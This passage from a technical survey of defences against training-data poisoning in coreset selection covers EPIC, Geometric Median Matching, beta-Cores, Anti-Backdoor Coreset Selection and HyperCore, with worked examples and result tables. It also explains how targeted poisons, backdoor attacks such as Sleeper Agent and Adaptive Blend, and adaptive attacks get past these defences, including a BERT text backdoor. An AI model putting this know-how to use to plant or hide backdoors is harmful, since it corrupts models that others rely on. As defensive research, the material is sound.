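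With several centres, the proof needs two more conditions. Each cluster must contain at least 4m points after trimming, and no remaining point may have a loss more than 4k times the average. In experiments on six real datasets, the method had smaller errors than earlier methods at every size tested, and it still worked well when the data did not meet these conditions. For the geometric median of a sample of US census records, 1,000 points gave an error of 1.2 per cent, while an earlier method needed 2,300 points for an error of just over 1.3 per cent.

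A summary that only has to be accurate for one fixed outlier budget, b, can leave out poisoned points. For the test dataset, one such summary puts weight 50 on −1 and weight 50 on +1, and omits the planted points at 100. At b = 2, its trimmed cost is within 2.1 per cent of the true value for every centre, so it meets the fixed-budget guarantee. At b = 0 and c = 0, its cost is 100 instead of 20,098, so it is not a robust coreset for every budget. The three-point summary with both planted points also meets the fixed-budget guarantee, so the guarantee does not require a summary to exclude them.

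### Trimming against an attacker

Suppose an attacker planted at most m points. The trimming budget allows removing exactly those points, so the lowest trimmed cost is no higher than the lowest cost on the clean data. The best trimmed solution therefore fits all but at most m of the clean points, at a total cost no higher than the clean optimum. If a solver finds the best trimmed solution on a robust coreset with ε = 0.1 instead, that total may be up to 22 per cent above the clean optimum. The bound does not cover the clean points that the trimming removed.

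The analyst has to choose m to use this bound. Huang, Jiang and colleagues chose it in their 2022 experiments by running ordinary k-means, sorting the points by distance from the centres, and looking for a visible break. The break is obvious in the test dataset, where the lowest trimmed cost drops from 9,997 to 98 at b = 2 and then barely changes. A robust coreset lets the analyst try every budget up to m without going back to the data.

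An attacker can place points so that the trimmed cost falls without a clear break as the budget grows, leaving no obvious place to stop. If six planted points lie at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the trimmed costs at c = 0 for budgets from 0 to 6 are 5,558, 1,462, 438, 182, 118, 102 and 98. Choosing a very large budget to be safe can remove genuine points too. On the original test dataset, a budget of 51 allows a solver to put the centre at −1 and remove all the points at +1 along with the poison, for a trimmed cost of zero. In real data, a large budget may remove a small group of genuine but unusual cases.

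A coreset still leaves the trimmed problem to solve. This is easy on a line with one centre, because the points that survive are always a run of neighbouring values and there are only m + 1 runs to check. It is much harder with several centres and many dimensions. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, the algorithms with strict guarantees are too slow in practice, while the faster ones usually remove more points than the budget allows. *Clustering What Matters* (2022) reduces the problem to ordinary k-median, but the running time includes a factor of (k + m)/ε raised to a power proportional to m, and running on a coreset does not remove that factor.

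A coreset can speed up practical heuristics. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested coresets on four datasets with five centres and between 200 and 1,500 outliers. With m + 800 points, the largest error across 500 random sets of centres was about 2.5 per cent. A plain random sample with the outliers added was less accurate. On 100,000 census records, a local search took about 40 minutes on the full data. On the coreset, it took 25 seconds, plus 4 seconds to build the coreset, and found a solution that was about equally good.

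Trimming fails against poison that lies among the clean points, and can make the attack more effective. In the earlier attack with 20 extra copies of +1, the tampered dataset has 49 points at −1 and 69 at +1. Suppose the analyst correctly guesses the number of planted points and sets the budget to 20. Removing 20 clean points at −1 gives the lowest trimmed cost, because the remaining data are more uniform. This moves the best centre to 0.41, from 0.17 without trimming. The clean cost is 17 per cent above its minimum at the trimmed centre, compared with 3 per cent at the untrimmed one.

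## Dropping isolated points and aiming at a robust centre

Trimming removes the points with the largest losses, so it misses poison that a model fits as easily as clean data. Such poison may still change a network in unusual ways during training. EPIC, a defence from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, compares the gradients of training examples and drops examples whose gradients resemble no others in their class. A later method, Geometric Median Matching, selects a subset around a centre that a few planted points cannot move far.

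### The poisoned images that matter

EPIC mainly addresses targeted attacks, which try to make the network mislabel a single image, the target. The attacker slightly alters some training images from another class without changing their labels. These images push the network towards giving the target the wrong label if their average gradient stays close to the gradient the target would have with that label.

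Researchers searched 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for the smallest group that still made the attack work. When the network was trained from scratch, about 8 per cent of the images, or 40, were responsible for the attack's success, and the rest contributed nothing. In transfer learning, where training changes only the last layer of an existing network, about 90 per cent were responsible.

The researchers attribute the difference to the number of parameters. In training from scratch, a poisoned image has to match a gradient with an entry for every parameter in the network, and small changes to its pixels rarely produce a match. In transfer learning, only the last layer's entries matter, so many more images can match them.

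As training proceeds, the gradients of the effective images move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. Each image starts from a different original, so its gradient also follows a different path from the others. Within a few epochs (passes through the data), before the network has learned the attacker's behaviour, each effective image is isolated, with a gradient that differs from those of clean images and of the other effective images. The ineffective images remain in larger groups within their class.

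Effective poisoned images do not reliably have high losses or low confidence. When the researchers dropped images by either criterion, they lost more clean images and still failed to remove the effective poisoned ones.

### Dropping points that represent only themselves

EPIC finds isolated examples with the same medoids that CRAIG uses to build a training subset:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period, which lasts 10 to 30 epochs when training from scratch.
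2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids by greedily maximising the facility-location function.
3. Assign every example to the medoid in its class with the most similar gradient.
4. Permanently drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

CRAIG keeps only the medoids, so it would keep the isolated examples that EPIC drops. EPIC keeps everything except the isolated medoids, so it compresses the data much less. To save time, EPIC measures the distance between gradients only at the input to the network's last layer.

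Suppose the attacker moves one of the two planted points in the test dataset from 100 to 200, and EPIC chooses two medoids in each round. In the first round, EPIC selects +1 and 200. The point at 100 is slightly closer to +1 than to 200, so 200 represents only itself and EPIC drops it. In the second round, EPIC selects +1 and 100, and drops 100. In the third round, it selects −1 and +1, which represent 49 points each, so it drops nothing.

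The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of its 50,000 training images poisoned. Gradient Matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, alters the poisoned images so that they have the required gradient. Sleeper Agent uses a similar method to plant a backdoor. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space, and Feature Collision tries to give each poisoned image the same features as the target.

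| Attack | Training | Attack success without EPIC | With EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | With EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Transfer learning | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning the whole network | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

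The results for Gradient Matching, and for Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, each come from 100 poisoned versions of the dataset. The other results come from 20 each. An attack that fails in all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 14 per cent, so the zeros in the table are less certain than they look.

In training from scratch, stronger protection lowered accuracy. Against the Gradient Matching attack over 200 epochs, choosing 10 per cent of the data as medoids reduced attack success to 2.3 per cent, with an accuracy of 92.5 per cent. Choosing 30 per cent reduced attack success to 0.7 per cent, but accuracy fell to 87.1 per cent. Two older filters that detect unusual features kept accuracy at 91 to 93 per cent, but about a tenth of the attacks still succeeded. A rival method that creates its own poison during training matched EPIC on attack success and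 accuracy in a shorter, 40-epoch test, but it took about two hours, compared with about 20 minutes for EPIC.

### A theorem about the poisoned data

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* also gives a theorem about how EPIC affects training. Let L be the total loss on the full dataset, including the poison, and let θ_t be the parameters after t steps of size η. Then

L(θ_t) ≤ (1 − ημ)^t · L(θ_0) + ρ(2G − ρ)/(2μ)

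Here ρ is the largest change in the gradient caused by dropping points, and G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient. The constant μ comes from assuming that half the squared length of the gradient is always at least μL, so training cannot get stuck where the loss is high. The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second term remains, but it is small if dropping the isolated points hardly changes the gradient.

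The theorem limits only the total loss on the poisoned training data, which doesn't include the target image. A network can therefore meet this limit and still resist the attack, even though the attack would succeed on a network that behaved exactly like one trained on all the data.

In the earlier two-number model of a backdoor, suppose b starts at 0, the harmless setting, and a defence drops all 250 poisoned examples. The gradient changes by at most 500, and the final cost on the full data, which is at least a million, is at most 250 higher, but b stays at 0 instead of moving to 1. The same theorem would hold for a filter that dropped 250 clean examples with equally small gradients and kept the backdoor. The theorem helps explain why accuracy stays high, but the evidence that EPIC stops attacks is entirely experimental.

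### When poisoned points sit together

With both planted points at 100, as in the original test dataset, EPIC never removes them, because the medoid at 100 represents two points and so doesn't count as isolated. EPIC's developers acknowledge that an attacker might defeat it by creating clusters of effective poisoned images. They argue that giving many images similar gradients throughout training would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack. They leave open whether a better choice of original images could produce such clusters.

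*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) argues that defences looking for departures from the majority are effective only when the attacker can poison a small share of the data. The paper discusses features, not gradients, but dropping points with isolated gradients may have the same weakness, because the more examples are poisoned, the more likely it is that some of them have similar gradients.

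De Gaspari and colleagues' own defence, for transfer learning, uses a different sign of poison. It records the average and variance of each image's features at many layers of the network, compares them with the typical values for each class, and drops the image if it is closest to a class other than the one on its label. An effective poisoned image must become more like the target's class, so this test can work even if the poisoned images resemble one another. They also found that poisoned images that had no effect on the network overlapped with clean images of their own class, which supports the distinction EPIC relies on. However, the typical values for a class are averages over all its images, including the poisoned ones.

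Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) say in *SAGE* that methods using no verified examples, including gradient-based coreset selection, also tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. SAGE instead starts from a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. It compares every other example with this set, using features learned from a separate collection of images, and gives more weight to the most similar examples.

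On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. Attack success was at most 5 per cent. Against backdoors, the only competing defence with significantly lower attack success discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

But someone has to identify some of the poison first, which may be hard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

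### A centre that one point cannot move

EPIC removes examples from the data. Geometric Median Matching, which Acharya, Dhillon and Sanghavi (2024) introduced in a workshop paper, instead selects a subset to match the data's geometric median. Many selection methods compare examples with the mean of their class or try to reproduce the mean of the whole dataset, so they choose the wrong examples if an attacker controls that mean.

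An attacker who knows the other points can use one planted point to put the mean of all n points at any location v. The planted point must be at

n · v − (sum of the other points)

For example, the 98 clean points in the test dataset add up to zero. Adding a single planted point at 4,950 would move the mean of all 99 points to 50.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move it arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for the mean and 1/2, the highest possible value, for the geometric median.

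The difference comes from squaring the distances. A point twice as far away pulls the mean twice as hard, but every point pulls the geometric median with the same strength. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The median of the test dataset is +1, and it stays there even if the attacker moves the planted points from 100 to a million. The attacker would need 98 planted points, as many as there are clean ones, to drag it away.

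A centre that cannot move far may still be inaccurate. The median is 1 away from the clean mean of 0, and using it as the centre doubles the clean cost from 98 to 196. This is less than the cost of 490 at the mean of the tampered data, but the error would remain however many points the analyst kept.

The theorem in the longer paper of 2025 includes this error. Let g be the number of clean points, b the number of corrupted ones and σ² the average squared distance of the clean points from their mean. Acharya and colleagues prove that the geometric median is within a distance δ of the clean mean, where

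δ² ≤ 8σ² · g²/(g − b)²

plus a small term for computing the median only approximately. For the test dataset, δ is at most 2.9. That is more than the actual error of the ordinary mean, which is 2. But if the planted points moved to a million, the ordinary mean would be at 20,000 while the limit of 2.9 would still hold. If 40 per cent of the data were corrupted, the limit would be about 8.5σ. It doesn't fall to zero without any corruption, because the median and mean of clean data can differ too.

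Acharya and colleagues also state that the geometric median always lies within the region spanned by the clean majority. This is true when all the points, clean and planted, lie on one line, but not in general. With clean points at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) and planted points at (0, 5) and (0, 6), the geometric median is at about (0, 0.58), off the line that contains all the clean points.

### Choosing points to match the median

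Having found the geometric median, the method looks for k examples whose mean is close to it. An encoder, which is a trained network that turns each image into a vector, supplies the coordinates. Finding the best k examples is computationally infeasible, so the method chooses them one at a time:

1. Start with a direction vector θ equal to the geometric median.
2. Choose the remaining example whose vector has the largest inner product with θ.
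3. Add the geometric median to θ and subtract the chosen example's vector.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the subset has k examples.

The vector θ tracks the running difference between the target and the chosen examples. If the subset contains too many examples from one region, θ points away from that region, so the next choices come from elsewhere. The method can therefore include varied examples instead of only the most typical ones.

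The distance between the subset's mean and the geometric median shrinks as 1/k. For a random sample, the distance between its mean and the mean of the data shrinks only as 1/√k. Getting ten times closer to the target takes about ten times as many chosen examples, or a hundred times as many random ones. The error δ between the geometric median and the clean mean remains in either case.

Matching a robust target does not guarantee that the chosen examples are clean. On the raw values of the test dataset, θ starts at +1, so a planted point at 100 has the largest product and the method chooses it first. The subset's mean is then far too high, so the next 49 choices are all at −1. These 50 points have a mean of 1.02, close to the target of 1, but they include a planted point and none of the clean points at +1.

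The theorem covers this case because it requires only that the vectors have bounded length. If the encoder gives all its vectors the same length, an example can't be selected in the first step merely because it is far out. The defence therefore depends on the encoder as well as the median, and according to the paper, a biased or poorly calibrated encoder may weaken the method.

### Corrupted images, labels and adversarial examples

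The experiments compared the method with random selection and several scores, including the forgetting count and EL2N. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained on 30 per cent of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The degraded images had noise, missing patches, low resolution, fog or motion blur. For the last two rows, the researchers altered images, in either many small steps or a single step, so that a trained network would misclassify them.

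| Corruption | Geometric Median Matching | Best other method | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| 20% of images degraded | 59.2% | 55.8% | 50.4% |
| 20% of labels wrong | 61.0% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| 35% of labels wrong | 58.4% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial images, many steps | 51.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Adversarial images, one step | 55.5% | 53.7% | 53.4% |

The method gained most when labels were wrong. A randomly mislabelled image usually looks unlike the other images in its supposed class, so it lies far from that class's centre. The gains were much smaller when the encoder was CLIP, a general-purpose network that had not been trained on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of labels wrong and 1,000 images kept per class, the method reached 71.0 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for keeping the images closest to the centre.

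The comparison has other weaknesses. The workshop paper took its results for rival methods from earlier work, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Wherever the 2025 paper reports accuracy for training on the whole corrupted dataset, it is higher than for any subset. With 20 per cent of labels wrong in Tiny ImageNet, another image collection, the method reached 41.9 per cent accuracy using 80 per cent of the data, while training on all the data reached 44.4 per cent. The method reduced the harm from using less data, but these tests do not show that removing corrupted examples improved the network.

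None of the experiments measured attack success. The adversarial images in the training data were there to make learning harder, not to plant a chosen behaviour, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about backdoors.

### Why more dimensions help the attacker

A breakdown point of 1/2 is less reassuring for large models because the bound on δ depends on σ, which grows with the number of dimensions. If each of d coordinates has a variance of 1, then σ is √d, and the clean mean can be farther from the geometric median as d increases.

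Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, found a more serious problem in linear and logistic regression where every training step follows the geometric median of the examples' gradients instead of their average. When honest examples outnumber poisoned ones, the attacker cannot move the median arbitrarily far in any single step. Hoang proves that the attacker can still make training stop at any model they choose, if the model has enough parameters.

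Suppose there are H honest examples and P poisoned ones, and the attacker chooses poisoned examples that fit the model the attacker wants perfectly. At that model, every poisoned example has a gradient of zero. Each honest gradient pulls the geometric median away from zero with a strength of 1, so the median stays at zero unless the combined pull of the honest gradients exceeds P.

In a space with many dimensions, honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions, and most of their pull cancels out. Hoang shows that if the honest inputs have no preferred direction, the average pull has a strength of at most 12/√D, where D is the number of parameters. The total is then about 12H/√D, which is less than P if D is larger than 144H²/P². The theorem uses a slightly larger threshold to allow for random variation:

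D ≥ 169 · H²/P²

With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. Adding honest and poisoned data in the same proportion does not raise it.

The theorem requires at least 6,272 · D ln D honest examples, or about 150 billion at that threshold, although another version covers smaller datasets if there are enough poisoned examples. It shows that training would stay at the attacker's model after reaching it, but not that training would always reach it. Hoang offers only an informal argument for neural networks.

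The experiments, which used other robust averages and let the attacker supply harmful gradients directly, suggest that the danger begins well before the threshold. With 5,000 honest examples, adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, and the best number of parameters fell as the amount of poison rose. With one of the robust averages, two poisoned examples seriously damaged a linear regression. A classifier for handwritten digits showed the same pattern with at most 1 per cent poison.

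Geometric Median Matching computes its median once, from the encoder's vectors, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the reasoning suggests caution about the results with wrong labels. Hoang argues that in D dimensions, an attacker who only flips labels does about √D times less harm than one who also chooses the inputs. A method that copes with random label errors may therefore fail against an attacker who designs the whole example.

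### Reducing the influence of unlikely points

*β-Cores* (Manousakas and Mascolo, 2020) develops a related defence for Bayesian inference, which computes a probability distribution over all candidate solutions, called the posterior, instead of choosing one. An ordinary Bayesian coreset is a small weighted subset that produces nearly the same posterior as the full data, so it also reproduces the effect of any outliers.

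β-Cores tries to match a different posterior, in which points that are very unlikely under a candidate solution have less influence. A setting β controls how quickly their influence falls. If the model assumes that the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 around a centre c, a point x pulls the centre with a strength proportional to

(x − c) · e^(−β(x − c)²/2)

When β is zero, a point's pull on the centre grows with its distance, as it does for the mean. With β = 0.01 and the centre at 0, a clean point at +1 has a pull of 0.995. A planted point at 100 has almost none, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, but one at 10 has a pull of 6.1, the largest possible for this β. A higher β would lower that maximum but also reduce the pull of unusual clean points.

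This resembles the trimmed cost, except that influence fades gradually and the analyst chooses β instead of the number of outliers. The algorithm then builds the summary greedily, repeatedly adding the point that best corrects the remaining difference from the desired posterior and then adjusting all the weights.

In one experiment, Manousakas and Mascolo generated 5,000 points in 20 dimensions and replaced up to 30 per cent of them with a distant group. Earlier Bayesian coresets included points from that group, and their posteriors approached the posterior for the corrupted data as the summaries grew. β-Cores selected clean points and stayed close to the clean posterior. Its results became less stable once the summary exceeded about 60 points, when some outliers could enter it. The researchers attribute this to the low value of β they had chosen so that the method would also work on clean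 data.

They also tested logistic regression on three datasets with noisy inputs and flipped labels. The other methods typically lost more than 5 percentage points of accuracy, while β-Cores with a well-chosen β performed about as well as it did on clean data. In another test, they divided hospital records into 165 groups by age, race and gender, some with up to 20 per cent outliers. β-Cores exceeded 75 per cent accuracy using at most two of the groups, and it mostly left out the contaminated ones.

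The corruption in these tests was random or came from a distant group, and no attacker tailored it to the method. In the experiments that combined β-Cores with a neural network, the summary also started with a batch of points known to be clean. Manousakas and Mascolo left the harder case, in which the starting points include outliers, for future work.

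## Selecting by how uncertain the model is

β-Cores reduces the influence of points that fit a model badly, but backdoored examples usually fit well. During training, a network soon gives the attacker's label nearly all of the predicted probability, while its predictions for many clean examples stay uncertain for much longer. Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, which Zhao and Wressnegger introduced in 2026, makes use of this difference. It keeps the examples with the most uncertain predictions and trains a new network on those alone.

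The selected subset has no weights and does not have to reproduce the total loss on the tampered data, so it can leave out poisoned points that an ε-coreset would have to represent. No theorem guarantees that it will leave them out.

### Why backdoored examples are easy to learn

A trigger gives a network a simple clue that always points to the same label. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each time training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the images poisoned. Under every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs. The researchers consider this a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs many more poisoned examples.

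However, deleting the examples with the lowest loss is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average is low, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Li, Koren and colleagues propose a defence called ABL, which isolates the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest loss early in training. It then trains the network to move away from their labels, which weakens the link between trigger and label.

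Zhao and Wressnegger look for useful clean examples instead of trying to find all the poisoned ones. A network can do without many of its clean examples, so the selection can discard some of them. In their conference slides, they argue that an imprecise split of the data is more robust than a precise one.

For example, in the labelled version of the test dataset, the attacker gives the two points at 100 the same negative label as the points at −1. The logistic classifier with the lowest total loss gives each planted point a 75 per cent probability of being negative, as the attacker wanted, and gives every clean point a probability close to 50 per cent. The entropy of the prediction is 0.56 for the planted points and 0.69 for the clean ones. Keeping the 98 most uncertain points therefore removes exactly the two planted ones, and a classifier trained on the rest can separate the classes perfectly.

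### Comparing scores on poisoned images

Several existing selection scores also give priority to examples that are difficult for a network, so they might exclude poison without being modified. Zhao and Wressnegger tested them on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of its 50,000 training images poisoned. The main comparison used Blend, which overlays a faint picture on each poisoned image. They retested some of the scores on WaNet, which warps images slightly and whose backdoor a network learns more slowly.

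| Selection method | Result |
|---|---|
| k-centre coverage, GLISTER, DeepFool | Unstable results, too much poison or much lower accuracy |
| Forgetting count, GraNd | Normal accuracy, but no reliable protection against Blend |
| EL2N | Blend succeeded 2 to 6 per cent of the time, but WaNet still succeeded often |
| Entropy at one epoch | Often less poison than in the full data, but large differences between runs |
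| Entropy summed over epochs | Almost no poison under Blend, but some under WaNet in larger subsets |

GLISTER chooses examples for their effect on held-out data, and DeepFool chooses those near the boundary between classes.

Entropy at a single epoch is unstable because a network eventually becomes confident about most clean images too. Suppose entropies run from 0 to 1, and a poisoned image has values of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 over five epochs. An easy clean image might have 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both are at 0 by the last epoch, but their averages are 0.1 and 0.3. The average preserves the early difference and smooths out random changes between epochs.

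EL2N also protected much better against Blend when Zhao and Wressnegger accumulated it across epochs than when they computed it separately at each epoch. Accumulated least confidence, which uses only the probability of the most likely class, still left a lot of poison in the subset. The accumulated margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, left almost none. Accumulated entropy gave the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success of these three scores.

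### Building the subset

The full defence adds two things to accumulated entropy: a warm-up period and a step that makes the network less certain about clean images. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole tampered dataset for 10 epochs.
2. Find the average entropy, over those epochs, of the images that the network classifies according to their labels. Count the images whose own average is higher. This count becomes the size of the subset.
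3. Continue for 40 epochs. In each one, train on all the data, then "unlearn" the images with above-average entropy, and then record the entropy of every image.
4. Average each image's recorded values and keep the images with the highest averages, up to the size set in step 2.
5. Discard the network and train a new one from scratch on the chosen images.

The quantity in step 4 is called the cumulative entropy. For T epochs, it is

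CENT(x) = (1/T) Σ scaled entropy of x at epoch t, summed over the T epochs

The scaling sets the lowest entropy in each epoch to 0 and the highest to 1. Without it, early epochs would count more than late ones, because most predictions are uncertain early in training.

The unlearning in step 3 uses softened labels. With ten classes and the paper's setting, the network learns to give an image's own label a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine labels 0.09. This prediction has 98 per cent of the maximum entropy. The images chosen for unlearning are mostly clean, because the network already predicts most of the poisoned images confidently, so this step widens the gap in uncertainty between the two groups. ABL, by contrast, unlearns the suspected poison. Any loss of accuracy on clean images in step 3 matters less because step 5 discards the network. A low learning rate and a penalty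 on large parameter changes keep the network from collapsing before then.

Step 2 ignores misclassified images when it sets the threshold. They tend to have high entropy, so including them would raise the threshold and shrink the subset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, including them reduced the subset from 82 to 49 per cent of the data, and accuracy fell from 61.1 to 38.5 per cent.

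### Results against eight attacks

The main experiment tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 using ResNet18, a standard network. Seven of them poisoned 5 per cent of the images. The eighth, which leaves labels unchanged, poisoned half of the images in one class. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

The comparison included ABL and four other defences that need no verified clean data. DBD first learns image features without using the labels. CBD trains a second network to be as independent as possible of a backdoored one. V&B uses a backdoored network to identify suspicious images. Harvey, from Zhao and Wressnegger's earlier paper *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trains a reference network to recognise poison. For each defence, the table gives the highest attack success as the five-run average for the attack that did best against it.

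| Defence | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 25.6% | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| DBD | 28.7% | 99.8% | 92.5% |
| CBD | 43.9% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| V&B | 21.5% | 96.0% | 93.9% |
| Harvey | 15.3% | 75.4% | 93.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection | 1.8% | 5.7% | 94.4% |

Training on all the tampered data also gave an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent, so the new defence barely lowered accuracy on ordinary images. An attack success rate of about 1 per cent, typical for six of the eight attacks, is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A clean classifier that is wrong 6 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes would give the attacker's label to about 0.7 per cent of images from other classes.

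The subsets contained about 55 per cent of the data, and at most 0.54 per cent of the selected images were poisoned. The highest share occurred with Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. That subset contained about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images, whereas a random subset of the same size would contain about 1,400. Adaptive Blend also had the 5.7 per cent success rate.

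Some of the gap between defences may come from the test conditions. Zhao and Wressnegger ran most rival methods with default settings, and note that ABL's main setting is sensitive to the type of attack. ABL's success rate against WaNet averaged 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points, so it worked in some runs and failed in others. The comparison also omits Shen's *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense* (2025), which reported an average improvement of more than 20 per cent over existing defences on a measure that combines attack success and accuracy.

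The results were similar on other image collections. For traffic signs, attack success averaged 1.4 per cent and reached 7.9 per cent at worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, six of the seven attacks succeeded at most 0.5 per cent of the time, and the seventh succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time, judging by its combined score. Accuracy there usually stayed within a percentage point of its level under normal training, but under one attack it fell from 61.3 to 58.0 per cent.

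A defence also has to work when nobody has attacked the data. On clean CIFAR-10, training on the selected subset reached 94.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.6 per cent for the full dataset. On clean Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 61.2 and 62.2 per cent, while ABL reached only 37.5 per cent. Training on the smaller final set largely offset the time spent on selection, so the whole procedure took between 0.75 and 1.25 times as long as ordinary training.

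Zhao and Wressnegger also compared their method with a defence that starts from ten verified clean images per class. With that defence, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.8 per cent and reached a maximum of 34.8 per cent, so a little trusted data did not make up for a weaker selection method.

Text classification gave less clear results. BERT, an older language model, was used to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An attack triggered by inserting a rare word succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent under SEEP, an earlier defence for text. Another attack, triggered by sentence structure, succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent under SEEP.

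Rarer poison may be harder to exclude, because a network takes longer to learn a trigger that seldom appears in the training data. When poison made up 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, the subsets sometimes included a few poisoned images, although attack success stayed below 5 per cent. Zhao and Wressnegger discuss no rate below 1 per cent, but Li, Koren and colleagues found that four of six attacks succeeded almost every time at 0.5 per cent. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poison was thousands of times rarer still, so these image results provide little evidence about whether the method would protect a large language model.

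### Poison designed against the defence

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to make poisoned images look uncertain or slow to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested several such attacks. In one test, the attack success rate reached 11.7 per cent for Adaptive Blend and stayed below 4 per cent for four of the other six attacks. In four further tests, the average success rate was below 5 per cent.

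One of those four used a dataset already cut to its most informative half, which left fewer clean images to spare. The defence therefore kept about three quarters of the images, and accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. Removing poison after compressing a dataset may thus lower accuracy more than removing it beforehand.

In the hardest test, the best attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time against the defence. It had been modified to make its poison harder to detect, which also made it less effective. Without any defence, the modified attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time, while the usual form succeeded almost every time. In a milder version of the test, no attack succeeded more than 14 per cent of the time. These results support the argument that an effective trigger has to be easy to learn, but a backdoor that works 30 per cent of the time can still be a serious problem. The defence's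 developers designed all of these tests, and an independent attacker might find a better trade-off between stealth and effectiveness.

Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that their defence has no theoretical foundation. They also note that it keeps more data than the best subset of a clean dataset would need, and that it does not reduce the success of sophisticated attacks such as Adaptive Blend to the minimum.

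### When the uncertain examples are the bad ones

The defence relies on labels being mostly correct apart from the poison, and it can fail when they aren't. For example, suppose the two planted points in the test dataset were at +1 instead of 100 but kept their negative labels. A well-trained classifier would then give each of the 51 points at +1 a 96 per cent probability of being positive, and it would be almost certain about the 49 points at −1. Keeping the 51 most uncertain points would retain both wrong labels and discard every clean negative example.

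Entropy doesn't depend on the labels, so it cannot separate the wrong ones from the right ones here. EL2N can, because its squared error is 1.85 for the two mislabelled points and 0.003 for the others at +1. But most selection methods keep the examples with the largest errors, so selecting by EL2N would choose the mislabelled points first.

In *HyperCore*, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage this does. They changed 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained networks on subsets chosen by different methods. The table gives the accuracy when each method kept 30 per cent of the images.

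| Selection method | Original labels | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GraNd | 88.3% | 44.8% |
| GRAD-MATCH | 89.6% | 55.6% |
| GLISTER | 88.8% | 57.2% |
| CRAIG | 90.0% | 58.4% |
| k-centre coverage | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Forgetting count | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| HyperCore | 88.6% | 89.1% |

When GraNd kept only 10 per cent of the images, accuracy fell to 10.6 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The dataset contained 5,000 wrong labels and the subset held 5,000 images, so almost all the images GraNd kept may have been mislabelled. The forgetting count performed well here, although it had failed to protect against Blend.

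HyperCore keeps typical examples. For each class, it trains a small network that places images with that class's label near a central point and pushes all other images away. It then draws a boundary around the centre and discards the class's images that lie outside. It chooses the boundary that maximises the share of the class's images inside minus the share of other images inside. A boundary that contains 90 per cent of the class and 5 per cent of other images scores 0.85, while one that contains 95 and 20 per cent scores 0.75.

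This rule removes more data when more labels are wrong. With the original labels, HyperCore removed 0.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 and matched the accuracy of training on all the data. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, it removed 16.4 per cent of the data and reached 94.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.8 per cent for full training. With 40 per cent wrong, it removed about half of the data and was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than full training.

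Moser and colleagues warn that the boundaries may be less reliable for classes with very little data. Their experiments used random wrong labels but no triggers. A shared trigger could make backdoored images look typical of the attacker's chosen class, and HyperCore would then keep them.

Zhao and Wressnegger treat high summed entropy as a reason to keep an image, but Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, treat it as a sign that the image may be mislabelled. They tracked medical images during training and found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images but stayed high for mislabelled ones.

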